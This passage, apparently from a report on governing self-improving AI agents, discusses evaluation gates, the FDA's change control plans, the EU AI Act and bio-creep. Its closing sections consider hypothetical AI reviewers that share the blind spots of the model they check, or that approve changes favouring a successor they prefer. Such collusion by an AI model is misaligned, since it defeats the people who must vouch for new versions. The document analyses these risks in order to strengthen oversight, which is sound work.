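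This is a worst case, as in the argument that harm is undecidable. A gate can avoid it by giving each program a time limit and testing a fixed number of proposals. The program that causes the worst case has to run the gate itself, which it can't finish within the limit. But the gate then guarantees improvement only in the score it measures within that limit.

Moser and colleagues show how far this score can diverge from the true one. Suppose the first version solves 10 tasks correctly but exceeds the time limit on all of them, so its measured score is 0. Each revision makes the agent fast enough to finish one of these tasks within the limit but unable to do another. After five accepted revisions, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens without anyone trying to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a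 longer time limit would reveal the loss.

A fixed test can also become less useful as the agent improves. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator evolves along with the agent, so that the test keeps getting harder. This may help the agent improve, but it makes versions harder to compare, because a score of 90 per cent on last month's test doesn't mean the same as 90 per cent on this month's. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for changing the evaluator. The laboratory could let its tests of ability evolve and keep its safety tests fixed.

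Another option is to limit what can change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a design that freezes the base model and allows changes only to a small component that steers it and to the surrounding software. The gate can only select among behaviours that the base model already produces. This makes the link between versions easier to defend but limits how much the agent can improve.

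### Change control in regulated products

Regulators of medical devices already have to decide when a new version needs a new assessment. Manufacturers would delay useful corrections if every software update required full approval, but the original approval would soon mean little if no update did.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device that uses machine learning. Congress gave it explicit authority to do so in 2022. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan might allow a company to use scans from additional hospitals to retrain a program that detects tumours, as long as the program's accuracy on a specified test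 stays above a set level. That plan wouldn't cover using the program to recommend treatment.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the initial assessment don't count as substantial.

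Both approaches therefore link one version to the next by assessing a range of changes before anyone makes them. They differ mainly in who does the assessment. The FDA reviews the plan, while the AI Act lets providers assess many kinds of high-risk system themselves.

If a regulator accepts each version that is at most 1 percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by 50 points over 50 versions without any version failing its comparison. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this gradual decline in medical software in 2021 and called it *bio-creep*. A regulator can limit it by also comparing each version with the one it originally approved.

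The laboratory could write a similar plan for its agent. New invoice templates might require only the standard tests, while a new tool or language model would require a review of the whole assurance case. Such a plan is harder to write for a general agent than for a program that reads scans, because a new model can change the agent's behaviour in every task at once. A general agent's intended purpose is also so broad that few changes would clearly fall outside it.

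### AI systems that help to build their successors

A change plan assumes that someone other than the system proposes and tests the changes. AI systems now do some of this work themselves. AI companies say their models write a large share of their code, and OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher. These companies report their own progress and have a commercial interest in appearing advanced. The share of code is also a poor measure of contribution, because a thousand routine lines may matter less than one decision about what to train.

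OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) identifies setting research direction as the bottleneck that keeps humans involved. It also finds very little work on measuring self-improvement well enough to inform governance.

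The share of the work that AI systems do, whatever its exact size, affects who can vouch for a new version. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 changes between two versions are harmful. A reviewer who misses 10 per cent of harmful changes lets 1 through on average. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the changes, it may have the same blind spots and miss half of the harmful changes, letting 5 through. A model that prefers a particular kind of successor could also approve changes that favour it.

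Moser and colleagues suggest basing some decisions on evidence from outside the automated loop, and their theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a human. However, human approval adds little assurance if the person reads only a summary by the model that made the changes. The people who approve a new version need tests and records that neither that version nor its predecessor could edit, and enough time to examine some of the changes directly.
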